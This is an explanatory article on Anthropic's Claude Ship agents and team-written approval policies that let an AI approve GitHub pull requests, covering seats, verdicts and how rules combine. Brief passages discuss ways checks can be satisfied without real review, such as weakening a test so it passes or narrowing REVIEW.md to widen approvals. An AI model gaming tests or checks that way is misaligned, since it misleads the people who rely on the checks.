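# Team-defined approval policies in Anthropic's Claude Ship

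## Pull requests, human approval and the launch of Claude Ship

Claude Ship is a set of AI agents that handle proposed changes to software. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, launched it in beta on 23 November 2026 for teams that keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The agents read a proposed change, try to fix any problems and, if the team's written rules permit, approve it. These rules are the team's approval policy, a file stored with the code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the main documentation page for the approving agent, gives the example of a policy that requires two people to approve billing code but only one to approve test data once an AI review has passed.

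AI tools had been reviewing code for some time, but teams usually let a change into a product only after a second person had agreed to it. Letting an AI give some of that approval is new, and it raises practical questions about what a team can write in its policy and how the policy takes effect. A harder question is what a team loses when nobody except the author, or nobody at all, has looked at a change. The answers depend on how GitHub handles changes.

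### One small change on GitHub

*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a very minor case in which Anthropic's documentation confused a customer by implying that a certain kind of access key could retrieve usage data for two of the company's subscription plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic AI product, whether anyone was already fixing this, and Claude Tag proposed a correction.

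The files of a project like this live in a repository, which also keeps a record of their earlier versions. A repository can have several branches, or parallel lines of work, and the team builds its product from the default branch, often named "main". To correct a sentence, an author (here an AI) creates a separate branch, edits the sentence there and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. The pull request has its own page, where colleagues can see which lines would be removed and which would replace them. GitHub's *About pull requests* says this turns a set of code changes "into a conversation".

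Continuous integration (CI) and review can then begin. CI runs automated builds and tests on the proposed change. For a documentation fix, it might rebuild the help pages and look for broken links; for a change to a payment system, it might run thousands of tests. Each result appears on the pull request as a passed or failed check. In a review, someone reads the change and comments on it. A reviewer on GitHub can leave comments only, ask for changes, or approve, and only the last option records an approving review.

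A failed test or a missing approval blocks a merge only if the team has set a branch rule, a GitHub setting that defines the conditions a change must meet before it can be merged. According to GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, teams can use these rules to block pull requests that fail their checks or to require a set number of approving reviews. An automated check that must be met under a branch rule is called a required check. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a required check can let a change through even if its status is skipped or neutral rather than successful.

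A team may also care about who approves a pull request. GitHub's CODEOWNERS file pairs paths in the repository with the people or teams responsible for them. The documentation folder, for example, might belong to the documentation team. When the matching branch rule is on, a code owner must approve any pull request that changes a file they own. CODEOWNERS assigns owners by location, so correcting a typo and rewriting a security warning in the same file require the same approval.

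In Anthropic's example, the AI reviewer found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed the team's approval policy. The pull request merged that evening, adding the new sentence to the default branch.

### Reviewing, approving and merging

GitHub treats these as separate events, though programmers often talk about them as one because the same colleague may do all three within a minute. A review can end with only comments, and it doesn't change any code.

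An approval is a reviewer's recorded statement that a change may be merged, as the change stood at the time. Teams can set GitHub to dismiss an approval as stale if the author adds new code afterwards, so that somebody has to approve again. Without this setting, an author could get approval for one version and merge another.

Merging a pull request changes the product, and the person who merges it need not be the person who approved it. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with push access (permission to write to the repository) can merge. A team can also have GitHub merge automatically. With auto-merge on, a pull request merges as soon as it meets every requirement; with a merge queue, GitHub merges waiting pull requests once their required checks have passed. A team can close an approved pull request without merging it. It can also revert a merged one,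 though this doesn't undo any effects the change has already had on users.

Saying that an AI "approves code" can mean quite different things. If auto-merge is on and only one approval is missing, the AI's approval causes the code to be merged into the default branch. If a person always does the merging, that person can still review the code first. In a repository with no branch rules, an approval is recorded but does not affect whether the code can be merged.

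### Why teams ask for a second person

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so a branch rule that requires one approval normally means a second person must approve the change. Many teams have such a rule. *Branch Protection Rules*, from the Brown University computing group CCV, recommends requiring at least one approval. Training notes from KodeKloud, which teaches software operations, use one or two approvals as their example.

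In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an account from the group that builds Anthropic's coding tool, Wang (2026) writes that code review serves both to find and fix issues before they ship and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. A colleague who has read a change can repair it when the author is on holiday. The rule also prevents a careless or dishonest author, or an intruder with one stolen password, from putting code into the product alone.

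The custom was practical because, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Review therefore kept pace, and the team learned how its system fitted together along the way. Coding agents reversed this imbalance, because they can produce a thousand lines in moments while people read no faster than before.

Wang reports that, by Anthropic's own count, changes landing in its main shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, the May volume would occupy about 50 people for a full eight-hour day, and the September volume more than 600. Few companies handle that many changes, and a count of changes doesn't measure their size, so the figures show what heavy use of agents can lead to rather than what most teams face. Still,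 the complaint about code review is common. Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) describes the queue of pull requests as the new constraint on software teams. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* adds that AI-written code is harder to check not only because of how fast it is produced but also because it differs from what human engineers write, which makes its bugs more difficult to spot.

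GitHub's branch rules count approvals, and a reviewer can approve a change with one click, whether they read it carefully or only glanced at it. When too much code arrives, either finished work waits in a queue for a reader or people approve changes they have barely read. The second outcome is worse in one respect, because the record looks the same as before. Agents also reduce the number of people who know the code, from two when a person wrote it and a colleague read it to perhaps none when an agent writes it and a colleague skims it.

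Wang concludes that a team should ask what could go wrong with a given change and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it, and that whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for those questions. This is a reasonable argument for sorting changes by risk instead of requiring the same approval for all of them. But it applies mostly to the first job of review, finding bugs, and an automated reviewer that found every bug would still not help the team understand its own code.

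### From "a human call" to a written policy

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced Code Review, an agent that reads pull requests and posts findings on them. *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early* (Ticong, 2026) reported the launch on 9 March. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year, and customers reported that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. At launch, Code Review did not approve pull requests, because "that's still a human call". Its purpose was to let human reviewers cover what was actually shipping.

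Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a course for software teams, likewise explains that findings neither approve nor block a pull request on their own and that branch protection still requires a code owner's approval.

By 15 October 2026, when Wang described its practice, Anthropic's Claude Code team was already using an AI classifier to sort its code changes by risk and decide whether each needed approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always needed human approval.

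Less than six weeks later, Anthropic offered customers a way to do something similar. In *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), its launch post of 23 November, Anthropic concedes that there is "a good reason" for having a person approve every change. Most teams want this, and they can easily keep up when people write every line. But many developers now build with agents, and Anthropic wanted to speed up the steps after a pull request. Its stated goal is to "ship code as fast as teams write it".

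Press coverage focused on approval. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Ship automates the final stage of the software development pipeline*, called its automation a development "that has not been seen before" and wrote that humans had always performed the final approval until then. That overstates the novelty, given what the Claude Code team had published in October. The change in November was that other companies could buy the arrangement and write its rules themselves. Wheatley also quotes Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, an analyst firm, who welcomed the direction but called it "a huge challenge" because companies release software in so many different ways. He expects early adopters "brave enough to try" to find out what Anthropic got right.

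Claude Ship has three agents:

- Code Review, which is generally available, reads a pull request against the rest of the code and posts findings.
- PR Steward, in public beta, pushes fixes for findings, failing checks and merge conflicts (clashes between changes to the same code).
- Claude Approvals, also in public beta, applies the team's policy, reports who still has to approve and may approve where the policy allows it.

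The March promise still holds in a narrow sense, because Anthropic gave the power to approve to a different agent from the one that looks for bugs. Anthropic also designed PR Steward not to approve or merge. But Claude Approvals can post an approving review, and Anthropic states that this review can satisfy a GitHub branch rule that requires one approval. The second person whom the rule used to guarantee may then never see the change.

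An AI wrote the documentation fix and an AI reviewed it, but a human documentation reviewer signed off before it merged. The fix shows the agents fitting into a team's routine, but it doesn't test how well they work without a person.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a command with nearly the same name, `/ship`, which has Claude open a pull request, review it and address any feedback. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command works even before an administrator has turned on any of the three agents. The decision to merge still depends on the repository's branch rules and the team's approval policy, if there is one.

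### Who can use Claude Approvals

Claude Approvals is available to organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. It works on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the version GitHub hosts for large organisations. This does not include GitHub installations that companies run on their own servers.

Some organisations on the right plan still cannot use Claude Approvals. Anthropic excludes those that have turned on Zero Data Retention, which limits what Anthropic stores of their data, and those that manage their own encryption keys. It also excludes organisations with settings for HIPAA (the American law on health privacy), FERPA (the American law on student records) or what Anthropic calls Access Transparency. Hospitals, universities and other institutions with strict duties over data are the most likely to have such settings, so early experience with AI approval will come disproportionately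 from companies with fewer of those duties.

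## Reviewing and fixing a change before approval

Before Claude Approvals applies a team's policy to a pull request, Code Review may read the change and PR Steward may rewrite parts of it. Both agents work without a policy. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* product page advises teams to add one agent at a time, starting with Code Review on a single repository.

### How Code Review looks for bugs

A review starts with the diff, the list of lines that a pull request would add and remove. Several agents on Anthropic's servers read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time. Each looks for a different kind of problem, such as logic errors, security vulnerabilities or regressions (working features that the change would break).

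The surrounding code matters because a bug often lies in how new lines interact with old ones. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the agent's documentation page as of August 2026, has a sample finding from a file that manages login sessions: "Token refresh races with logout, leaving stale sessions active". The program renews a user's login in the background, and if the user logs out at the same moment, the renewal can finish last and keep the session open. Someone who read only the renewal code could easily miss this.

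Language models that look for bugs also report some that aren't there, so a verification step checks each finding against how the code behaves and drops the false alarms. In its launch post, Anthropic describes this step as adversarial, which usually means that the checker tries to prove the finding wrong. Wang says that on the Claude Code team, verifiers vote on each finding.

Code Review then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line, with a summary for the whole pull request. A collapsed section under each comment explains why the agents flagged the problem and how they verified it. A review takes 20 minutes on average, according to documentation Anthropic published before the November launch.

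By default, the agents look for bugs that would break the product in use and ignore formatting and missing tests. A review without findings therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested the change well or thought about whether it was a good idea. The verification step, which removes false alarms, can also remove a real bug that is hard to demonstrate, and the team sees only the findings that remain.

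### Severity, and why a finding does not stop a merge

Code Review gives each finding one of three labels:

- **Important**: a bug that the author should fix before merging.
- **Nit**: a minor problem that is worth fixing but no reason to hold up the change.
- **Pre-existing**: a bug that was already in the code before this pull request.

Even an Important finding doesn't block a merge. Code Review reports its result as a check on the pull request, next to the CI results, and this check always ends as neutral. GitHub accepts a neutral status for a required check, so making this one required would at most delay the merge until the review finished.

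A team that wants findings to block merges can set its own CI to fail if there are any Important findings, using the machine-readable count for each severity on the last line of the check's details. It can also add a rule to its approval policy that requires a passing review before approval. Anthropic's Claude Code team is stricter than the product's default. Wang reports that open findings from Code Review or a separate security review block the team's merges.

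A review that crashes or times out also ends as neutral. The check's title shows the failure, but GitHub treats it the same as a review that found nothing. If the organisation has reached its monthly spending limit, Code Review skips the review and leaves a comment explaining why. A team that writes its own blocking check therefore has to decide what the check should do when there are no numbers to read.

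Developers can mark each finding as useful or wrong with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic uses the totals to tune the reviewer after the pull request merges, but the ratings change nothing on the pull request. Code Review also doesn't respond to written replies, so a developer who thinks a finding is mistaken has to resolve its comment thread by hand to dismiss it.

### Review levels and REVIEW.md

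Teams choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository, but Anthropic's product page doesn't define these levels. Anthropic does explain the separate scale, from low to max, for `/code-review`, a related command that lets developers review code from their own machines. At low, the command reports only the most certain findings. Higher settings cover more and include less certain findings. If the repository levels work the same way, a Deep review would find more real bugs but also raise more false alarms.

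Teams can control reviews in more detail by putting plain-language instructions for the reviewer in REVIEW.md, a text file at the top level of the repository. Teams can use it to redefine what counts as Important, list files to skip, add checks for every pull request or require more evidence for certain kinds of finding. Anthropic's example is for a backend service, the part of a product that runs on servers. It reserves Important for problems that would break the service's behaviour, leak data or prevent the team from undoing a release. It also limits each review to five nits, excludes generated files and adds a check that log entries contain no email addresses.

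Code Review also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of general project instructions for Claude Code. It reports new violations of these instructions as nits and flags anything in CLAUDE.md that a change makes out of date.

REVIEW.md guides a model but isn't a fixed rule that the software enforces. In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation described the file's contents as the highest-priority instructions for every agent in the review. A later version gives the file a smaller role. The agents that find and verify bugs receive it alongside Anthropic's default guidance, and those that rank and report findings consult it. Anthropic also warns that a long file dilutes the most important instructions.

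REVIEW.md can still affect approvals. Suppose a team's policy allows Claude to approve a change if Code Review reports no Important findings. If someone then narrows the definition of Important in REVIEW.md, more changes will qualify for approval, even though nobody has changed the policy.

### How PR Steward fixes a change

Unlike Code Review, which only comments, PR Steward writes code. It works on failing CI checks, merge conflicts, and review feedback from Code Review, another company's review tool or a colleague. It also keeps the pull request up to date with the default branch.

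A team can set PR Steward to start automatically or only on request. In Manual mode, a developer starts it by commenting `@claude steward` on the pull request. Anthropic recommends starting in Manual mode and switching to automatic once the team trusts PR Steward. Cornelißen (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation in *Claude Ship*, an article for the German website KIberblick, reports that the agent starts on open pull requests except drafts (marked as unfinished by their authors), those from forks (separate copies of a repository), and those opened by bots.

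The agent works in Anthropic's cloud, so the developer doesn't need to keep a computer running. Once it has a fix, it saves the new code as a commit (a recorded set of changes) and pushes (uploads) it to the pull request's branch. After every push, it leaves a comment describing what it changed and how to undo the change.

This comment is useful because a bad fix can pass every check. For example, a programmer can make a failing test pass either by correcting the code or by weakening the test. GitHub shows the same passed check in both cases, so a colleague has to look at the change to tell them apart.

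Developers steer the agent by writing `@claude` in a comment, followed by an instruction. They can stop it with `@claude stop`.

Anthropic's product page quotes two customers on how this works. Vatsal Bhatt, a director of engineering at the telecom company TELUS, says Code Review caught real issues before a human reviewer reached the pull request, and PR Steward helped contributors fix them. Alex Devkar of Carvana, which sells used cars online, says teams in a pilot spent less time working through review feedback. Neither gives figures, and Anthropic chose both statements to promote the product, so they are weak evidence of how often the fixes are right.

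According to Cornelißen, PR Steward, unlike Claude Approvals, runs on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies install themselves, if they have connected it to Claude. He also points out that PR Steward has no spending limit unless the customer sets one. This is a practical concern because PR Steward can start by itself and its use is billed by the amount of text it processes.

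### The /ship command

An administrator has to turn on PR Steward for a repository. A developer without such rights can get similar help on their own pull requests by typing `/ship` in Claude Code. As Osmani describes it, the command takes four steps:

1. It commits any changes the developer hasn't yet committed, creating a new branch if necessary. The developer sees a notice first and can cancel with the Escape key.
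2. It pushes the branch and opens a pull request under the developer's name.
3. It reviews the code with `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already covered that commit, and fixes the findings it judges to be valid.
4. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, conflicts and comments. It stops early if someone merges or closes the pull request.

The first step can surprise people because the command includes every pending change, not just those the developer had in mind. Osmani recommends checking the list of changed files beforehand. Anthropic has set some limits, however. In a public repository, `/ship` doesn't commit pending changes at all. Elsewhere, it leaves out files whose names suggest they contain passwords or other secrets, as well as files that set rules, including CLAUDE.md, REVIEW.md and everything in the `.claude/` folder.

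That folder contains the approval policy, so `/ship` won't commit a pending edit to the rules used to approve its own work. A developer can still commit the edit by hand and then run `/ship`.

During the seven-day watch, the command reads comments from the developer, people with write access to the repository, and Claude's own GitHub app. Developers can add other bots by name, and Claude checks their reports against the code before acting on them. In a public repository, where anyone can comment, limiting whose comments the command reads reduces the risk that an outsider could direct the agent.

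| | `/ship` | PR Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The developer, by typing the command | An administrator, for a whole repository |
| Where it runs | In the developer's Claude Code session | In Anthropic's cloud by default |
| Where it begins | With work on a branch; it opens a pull request if there is none | With a pull request that is already open |
| How to stop it | `/ship stop` | `@claude stop` in a comment |

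The command names are easy to confuse. Typing `/steward` in Claude Code has Claude use the developer's own session to look after an existing pull request, whereas commenting `@claude steward` on GitHub starts the agent in the cloud.

The `/code-review` command reads CLAUDE.md but ignores REVIEW.md, so the review inside `/ship` doesn't follow any review instructions the team has put there. If REVIEW.md requires a test for every new feature, `/ship` may find nothing wrong with a change that Code Review later flags. It may also fix something that the team has told Code Review to ignore.

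`/ship` opens the pull request under the developer's name, so GitHub treats the developer as the author even if Claude wrote every line. The developer therefore can't give the approval that a branch rule requires. The command's four steps don't include merging, and Pogorelec reports that merging also depends on the developer's own permissions.

### From finding to fix and back

Suppose Code Review finds the login bug described earlier and labels it Important. PR Steward pushes a commit that cancels the renewal when a user logs out, and it leaves a comment explaining the fix. Whether Code Review then looks at the new commit depends on a setting that the team chooses for each repository:

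- **After every push**: Code Review runs again on the new version. If the bug is gone, it resolves the comment thread by itself.
- **Once after PR creation**: Code Review ran when the developer opened the pull request or marked it as ready, and it doesn't run again. The thread stays open until a person resolves it or requests another review.
- **Manual**: Code Review runs only when someone asks for it.

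In any of these modes, a person with write permission can request one more review by commenting `@claude review`. Commenting `@claude review always` also makes Code Review run after each later push, unless the pull request is from a fork, in which case each review needs its own request. An approval policy can also affect when reviews run.

Anthropic described these settings before it launched PR Steward. The description covers every push to the branch, with no exception for an agent's commits, so PR Steward's fixes should get a review under the first setting. Under the second, a fix can go unreviewed. CI would still test it, but the review on the page would be of an earlier version of the code. A team that plans to rely on Code Review when approving changes has good reason to choose the first setting.

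The drawback of reviewing a change again after each fix is cost. Before the launch, Anthropic said a review cost $15 to $25 on average. Six reviews of a pull request, one when it opens and one after each of five fixes, would cost about $90 to $150 at that rate and take about two hours in total. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic now gives no fixed price per review, so these figures are only a rough guide.

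Repeated reviews can also keep producing minor comments, because each fix gives the reviewer new lines to comment on. Anthropic suggests adding a line to REVIEW.md that tells Code Review to post only Important findings after the first round. If PR Steward pushes a fix during a review, some findings may refer to lines that no longer exist. Code Review then lists those findings in its summary instead of attaching them to the code.

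When the loop works as intended, one Claude agent finds a bug, another fixes it and the first confirms that the bug is gone, without a person having to take part. Wang describes a similar process on the Claude Code team, where Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look, and compares it to a spellchecker that runs while people write. This process saves the human reviewer from routine mistakes, but the version the reviewer sees has already passed Claude's review and still contains any mistake that both agents missed.

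### Which agent can approve

Some early news coverage did not clearly separate fixing a change from approving it. Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster* (2026) describes a tool that is meant to help developers and "not to approve or merge code changes". This sentence follows a point about PR Steward and is true of that agent. The next point is that Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if the team's rules allow it. But the *Deccan Chronicle*, an Indian newspaper, used the sentence alone as the web page summary for the same Reuters story. Someone who saw only the headline and summary would wrongly conclude that no part of Claude Ship can approve code.

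Only Claude Approvals can approve a change, so the agent that writes a fix never approves it, although both are versions of Claude. Anthropic built the agents this way, but a team doesn't have to rely on that separation alone. A company that installs Claude's GitHub app grants it more permissions than Code Review needs, because other Claude features use the same app. Anthropic's product page advises teams to require the approvals they want before a merge by using GitHub's branch rules, which GitHub itself enforces regardless of what an agent tries to do.

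## What a policy file says and how its rules combine

Claude Approvals reads its instructions from the team's policy file, `.claude/approvals.yml`. The file is in YAML, a common settings format in which most lines have a name, a colon and a value, and a hyphen starts each list item. The team writes a rule for each group of files it wants to treat differently. Each rule gives a verdict, which sets what Claude may do with a change to those files and how many people the change needs.

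The example policy below is for an imaginary company that keeps its help pages in a folder named `docs` and the code that charges customers in one named `billing`.

```yaml
version: 1
mode: enforce
rules:
  - purpose: "Fixes to the help pages are routine."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "A billing mistake costs customers money."
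    paths: ["billing/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

### The fields

The first two lines apply to the whole file. `version` is the number of the file format, which settings files often include so that programs can still read old files after the format changes. `mode` determines whether Claude Approvals enforces the policy (`enforce`) or only reports what it would have decided (`observe`). A team that wants a trial has to write `mode: observe`. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, an article on a Taiwanese developer site, warns that leaving the line out puts the policy in enforce mode.

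Everything else belongs to `rules`, a list that has two items here. Each rule in the example has four fields.

`purpose` explains in ordinary words why the rule exists, for colleagues who read the file later. The verdict sets the actual requirement, so the purpose can become outdated when the verdict changes. If someone lowers the billing rule from two seats to one without updating its purpose, the file will still appear as strict as before.

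`paths` lists the files that the rule matches. Two asterisks match anything at any depth, so `docs/**` covers every file in the documentation folder and its subfolders, and `**` alone covers the whole repository. A rule can also have a condition that limits it to, for example, changes of a certain size or changes that a model classifies as risky.

`verdict` has two parts, `claude` and `seats`, which the team sets independently.

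Adding a policy can stop Code Review's automatic reviews, but `advisory` keeps them running on the files that the rule matches. It doesn't make Claude wait for a successful review before approving, so a team that wants this has to write it as a condition.

Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so if an author loosens a rule and changes billing code in the same pull request, the old rule still applies to that pull request. According to ryanvale, pull requests into other branches usually get no Claude Approvals check.

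### What a verdict lets Claude do

The `claude` part of a verdict has three possible values:

- **`approves`** lets Claude post an approving review, provided that no other applicable rule stands in the way.
- **`comments`** means that Claude doesn't approve. It still posts a comment with the reasons for the policy's decision, and people can approve the change in the usual way.
- **`blocks`** means that Claude holds the change back.

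Anthropic warns that a rule with the first value, `claude: approves`, doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. In the example, the help pages get a review only if the team has also set Code Review to run automatically, and even a bad result wouldn't prevent the approval. A colleague who sees the approval on GitHub will probably still assume that the reviewer has read the code. The approval shows that the policy allowed the change, but whether it also shows that an AI looked for bugs depends on how the team wrote the rule.

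The value `comments` is the usual choice for code that people should judge. It withholds Claude's approval without blocking anyone else's. The check on the pull request shows what is missing, with a title such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)".

The value `blocks` could suit files that nobody should normally edit, such as the record of past changes to a database. Cornelißen lists it as one of the three options but doesn't explain whether people can release a blocked change by approving it. A team that wants a second opinion without blocking the change is safer with `comments` and a higher number of seats. Whichever value the team chooses, Claude Approvals can hold up a merge only if the team has made its check required on GitHub.

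### Seats and approvals

A seat is a place that one person must fill to satisfy the policy. An approval on GitHub is a review that someone has to submit. Under a change announced in GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), an approval counts only towards the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

A colleague fills a seat by approving the pull request. Mawer (2026), a software developer, explains in *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* that the person who opened it also fills a seat, without approving, if they have write access to the repository. GitHub wouldn't let them approve it anyway.

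The number of seats is therefore usually one higher than the number of approvals people have to give. The table shows how many people other than the author must approve a change. The last column assumes that bots and authors without write access do not fill a seat, as Mawer's wording implies.

| Seats in the verdict | Author has write access | Author is a bot or has no write access |
|---|---|---|
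| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

When a team copies a GitHub branch rule into a policy, it has to account for the author, whom `seats` counts along with the approvers. A rule that requires one approval corresponds to `seats: 2`, and a rule that requires two corresponds to `seats: 3`. If a team that requires two approvals writes `seats: 2`, its policy will require only one.

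The same shift affects the check's titles. When a team member opens a pull request that needs two seats, the "1" in "(1/2)" can be the author, but a colleague could easily think someone has already approved.

Only people can fill seats, so Claude's approval doesn't fill one. In the documentation rule, the author fills the single seat and Claude also approves. GitHub counts approvals separately, and Claude's may be the one that a branch rule requires. A rule can also combine `claude: approves` with two seats, so that a change gets approval from both Claude and a colleague.

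### Requiring someone other than the author

According to Anthropic's product page, teams can choose whether the author counts. The short form, `seats: 1`, includes the author. To leave the author out, a team replaces the number with a longer description of who may fill the seat. Cornelißen gives this version for teams that want a real four-eyes principle, the rule that two people must look at everything:

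```yaml
seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

Here `count` is the number of seats and `from` describes who can fill them. `humans` allows any person, and the exclamation mark excludes the group after it, in this case the pull request's authors. One person who isn't an author must therefore approve.

For a change by a single team member, the longer version has the same effect as `seats: 2`, since both require approval from one colleague. If a bot opens the pull request, `seats: 2` requires two people, whereas the longer version requires one. The difference is more important when two developers write a change together. The first opens the pull request and fills a seat as its author. The second, who wrote half of the code, may be able to approve it and fill the other seat, which satisfies `seats: 2` although nobody else has reviewed the change. The longer version excludes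 "authors" in the plural. If that group includes everyone who contributed a commit, the two developers need approval from a third person.

A policy can also restrict who can approve a change. Anthropic's product page describes riskier changes that wait "for the people you name", so a billing rule could require someone from the payments team, whereas an ordinary seat accepts anyone. The `from` list is the natural place for this restriction. CODEOWNERS can already require a particular team's approval for a folder, but a policy can require it only for some changes in that folder, such as large ones, and set Claude's role in the same rule.

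Requiring approval from named people can cause delays that requiring only a number of approvals doesn't. If only two employees can give a required approval and both are on holiday, the change waits. Naming a larger group avoids the delay but weakens the reason for naming anyone.

### How the rules combine

A pull request often changes files in several folders, so more than one rule can apply to it. According to Anthropic, Claude Approvals reads the policy, finds the rules that apply and takes the strictest, and then counts approvals. Mawer says Claude posts an approving review only if every applicable rule has the value `approves`.

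The table applies this to the constructed policy. The author in each case is a developer with write access.

| Files changed | Rules that apply | Can Claude approve? | Seats | People needed besides the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | Documentation | Yes | 1 | None |
| Billing code only | Billing | No | 2 | One |
| Both | Documentation and billing | No | 2 | One |

In the first case, the developer corrects a sentence on a help page, so only the documentation rule applies. The developer fills the rule's one seat by opening the pull request, and Claude may approve it, so the policy doesn't require anyone else to read the correction.

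In the second case, the developer changes how the company rounds invoice totals. The billing rule applies and requires two people, and the developer counts as one of them. Claude only comments, so a colleague has to approve before the policy is satisfied.

The third pull request contains the new rounding method and a help page that explains it, so both rules apply. Claude can't approve it because the billing rule doesn't allow that, even though the documentation rule does. The stricter billing rule also raises the number of seats from one to two. The colleague's approval covers the entire pull request, including the help page, which wouldn't have needed a colleague if the developer had proposed it separately.

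Applying the strictest verdict to the whole pull request makes sense because GitHub merges a pull request as a unit. Claude can't approve the help page and leave the invoices for later. The policy therefore gives the developer a reason to split the work into two pull requests. Smaller changes are generally easier to review, but the help page might then describe a rounding method the company hasn't introduced yet.

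#### When neither rule is stricter

The billing rule is stricter than the documentation rule in both parts of its verdict, but two rules can also each be stricter in a different part. Suppose one rule lets Claude approve but requires three seats, while another only lets Claude comment and requires two. Claude can't approve a change that falls under both, because the second rule doesn't allow it. Anthropic's phrase "takes the strictest" leaves unclear how many seats the change needs. It needs three if Claude Approvals compares each part of the verdicts separately, but it might need only two if Claude Approvals picks one complete verdict as the strictest.

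Named groups raise a similar problem. One rule might require a person from the security team and another a person from the payments team. Neither rule is stricter, and a cautious system would require both people. A team that needs such a combination should first test it on a real pull request in observe mode. The team can avoid the first problem by also giving the rule with the most seats the strictest `claude` value.

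#### Why the order of rules doesn't matter

Because the strictest verdict applies, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. In a CODEOWNERS file, order does matter: if several lines match a path, only the last one applies, so a line near the bottom can override one near the top. Anthropic compares the approval policy to "a smarter CODEOWNERS file", and a developer who takes the comparison literally may expect a later rule to replace an earlier one.

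The strict method suits large companies, where several groups may edit the same policy. If the security group adds a rule that requires an extra approver for login code, the documentation group can't weaken it by adding a more generous rule further down. For files that already have a rule, another ordinary rule can only tighten the requirements or leave them unchanged. To loosen them, someone has to delete a rule, narrow the files it matches or change its verdict. Anyone reviewing a policy edit can therefore concentrate on what it removes or changes.

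A new rule needs more attention when it covers files that no earlier rule covered, because it can let Claude approve changes to those files for the first time.

### Files that no rule matches

Neither rule in the constructed policy covers files in a folder named `login`. Cornelißen reports that files without a rule get no approval, so Claude won't approve a change to a login file. The same should hold for a pull request that contains one help page and one login file, since a single approving review would cover both.

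If a team forgets to write a rule for a folder, this default keeps Claude from approving changes there without the team's agreement. It may not guarantee that a person looks at those changes, because withholding Claude's approval is different from requiring two seats, and a policy with no rule for a file sets no number of seats for it. A team that wants a colleague to read every change to the login code should write a rule for that folder and keep its branch rule on GitHub.

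A rule that matches everything seems like an obvious way to close such gaps. Anthropic's introductory policy has only this kind of rule. It requires two seats for every file in the repository and has Claude comment. But adding it to the constructed policy would have a side effect. A change to the help pages would fall under two rules, the new one for all files and the old one for documentation:

- The rule for all files has Claude comment and requires two seats.
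- The documentation rule lets Claude approve and requires one seat.
- The strictest verdict has Claude comment and requires two seats.

The documentation rule would stay in the file but have no effect. A team can't write "two people for everything except the help pages" by putting a general rule first and an exception after it. The team could list the stricter folders by name and leave out `docs`, but this brings back the original problem, because new folders won't be on the list. It could instead make the rule for all files as lenient as the most lenient rule in the policy and add stricter rules for particular folders, but then every new folder would start with the lenient rule.

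### Exceptions and overrides

A condition can create an exception by limiting when the stricter rule applies. If the rule for all files applies only to changes longer than 20 lines, then only the other matching rules determine the result for shorter changes. The condition has to be on the strict rule, because putting it on the lenient one would only make that rule apply less often.

The policy language also has an `override` field. Mawer writes that both `override` and `if`, the field for ordinary conditions, can read properties of the pull request or a model's answer to a question about it. He doesn't describe what an override changes. The name suggests that it replaces a verdict that would otherwise apply, which would fill the gap that the strictest-verdict method leaves.

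If overrides do work that way, adding a rule can loosen a policy after all. An override could remove the security group's requirement of an extra person for login code, though an ordinary rule could not. To find the minimum a policy requires for a given file, a reader would then have to check for overrides first and then find the strictest of the remaining rules.

Cornelißen notes that Anthropic has built in protection for a few files, including the policy itself, and no rule a team writes can let Claude approve a change to them on its own.

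### Three difficult cases for seats

#### One seat and a human author

A developer with write access changes a help page under the documentation rule, which requires one seat. The developer fills that seat by opening the pull request, so the rule doesn't require a second person.

An author's seat shows that someone with write access put their name to the change, but not how closely they examined it. The author has often read the code, and almost certainly has if they wrote every line by hand. But a developer who uses `/ship`, the command that Osmani describes, is the author on GitHub even if Claude wrote all the code. If that developer hasn't read it, one seat is filled even though nobody has looked at the change.

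#### No seats and a bot author

Many teams use bots that propose routine updates, such as replacing an outdated library (a package of code written by others) with its latest version. If the rule that matches an update has `seats: 0`, the policy doesn't require a person to approve it. Anthropic warns that a bot's change can then merge without anyone having seen it.

For a developer with write access, `seats: 0` and `seats: 1` have the same effect, because the developer fills the one seat automatically. The two values differ only for bots and people without write access. Setting `seats: 1` therefore requires a person to approve bots' changes without adding work to the developers' own changes. `seats: 0` makes sense only if the team has decided that certain changes by bots need no human attention.

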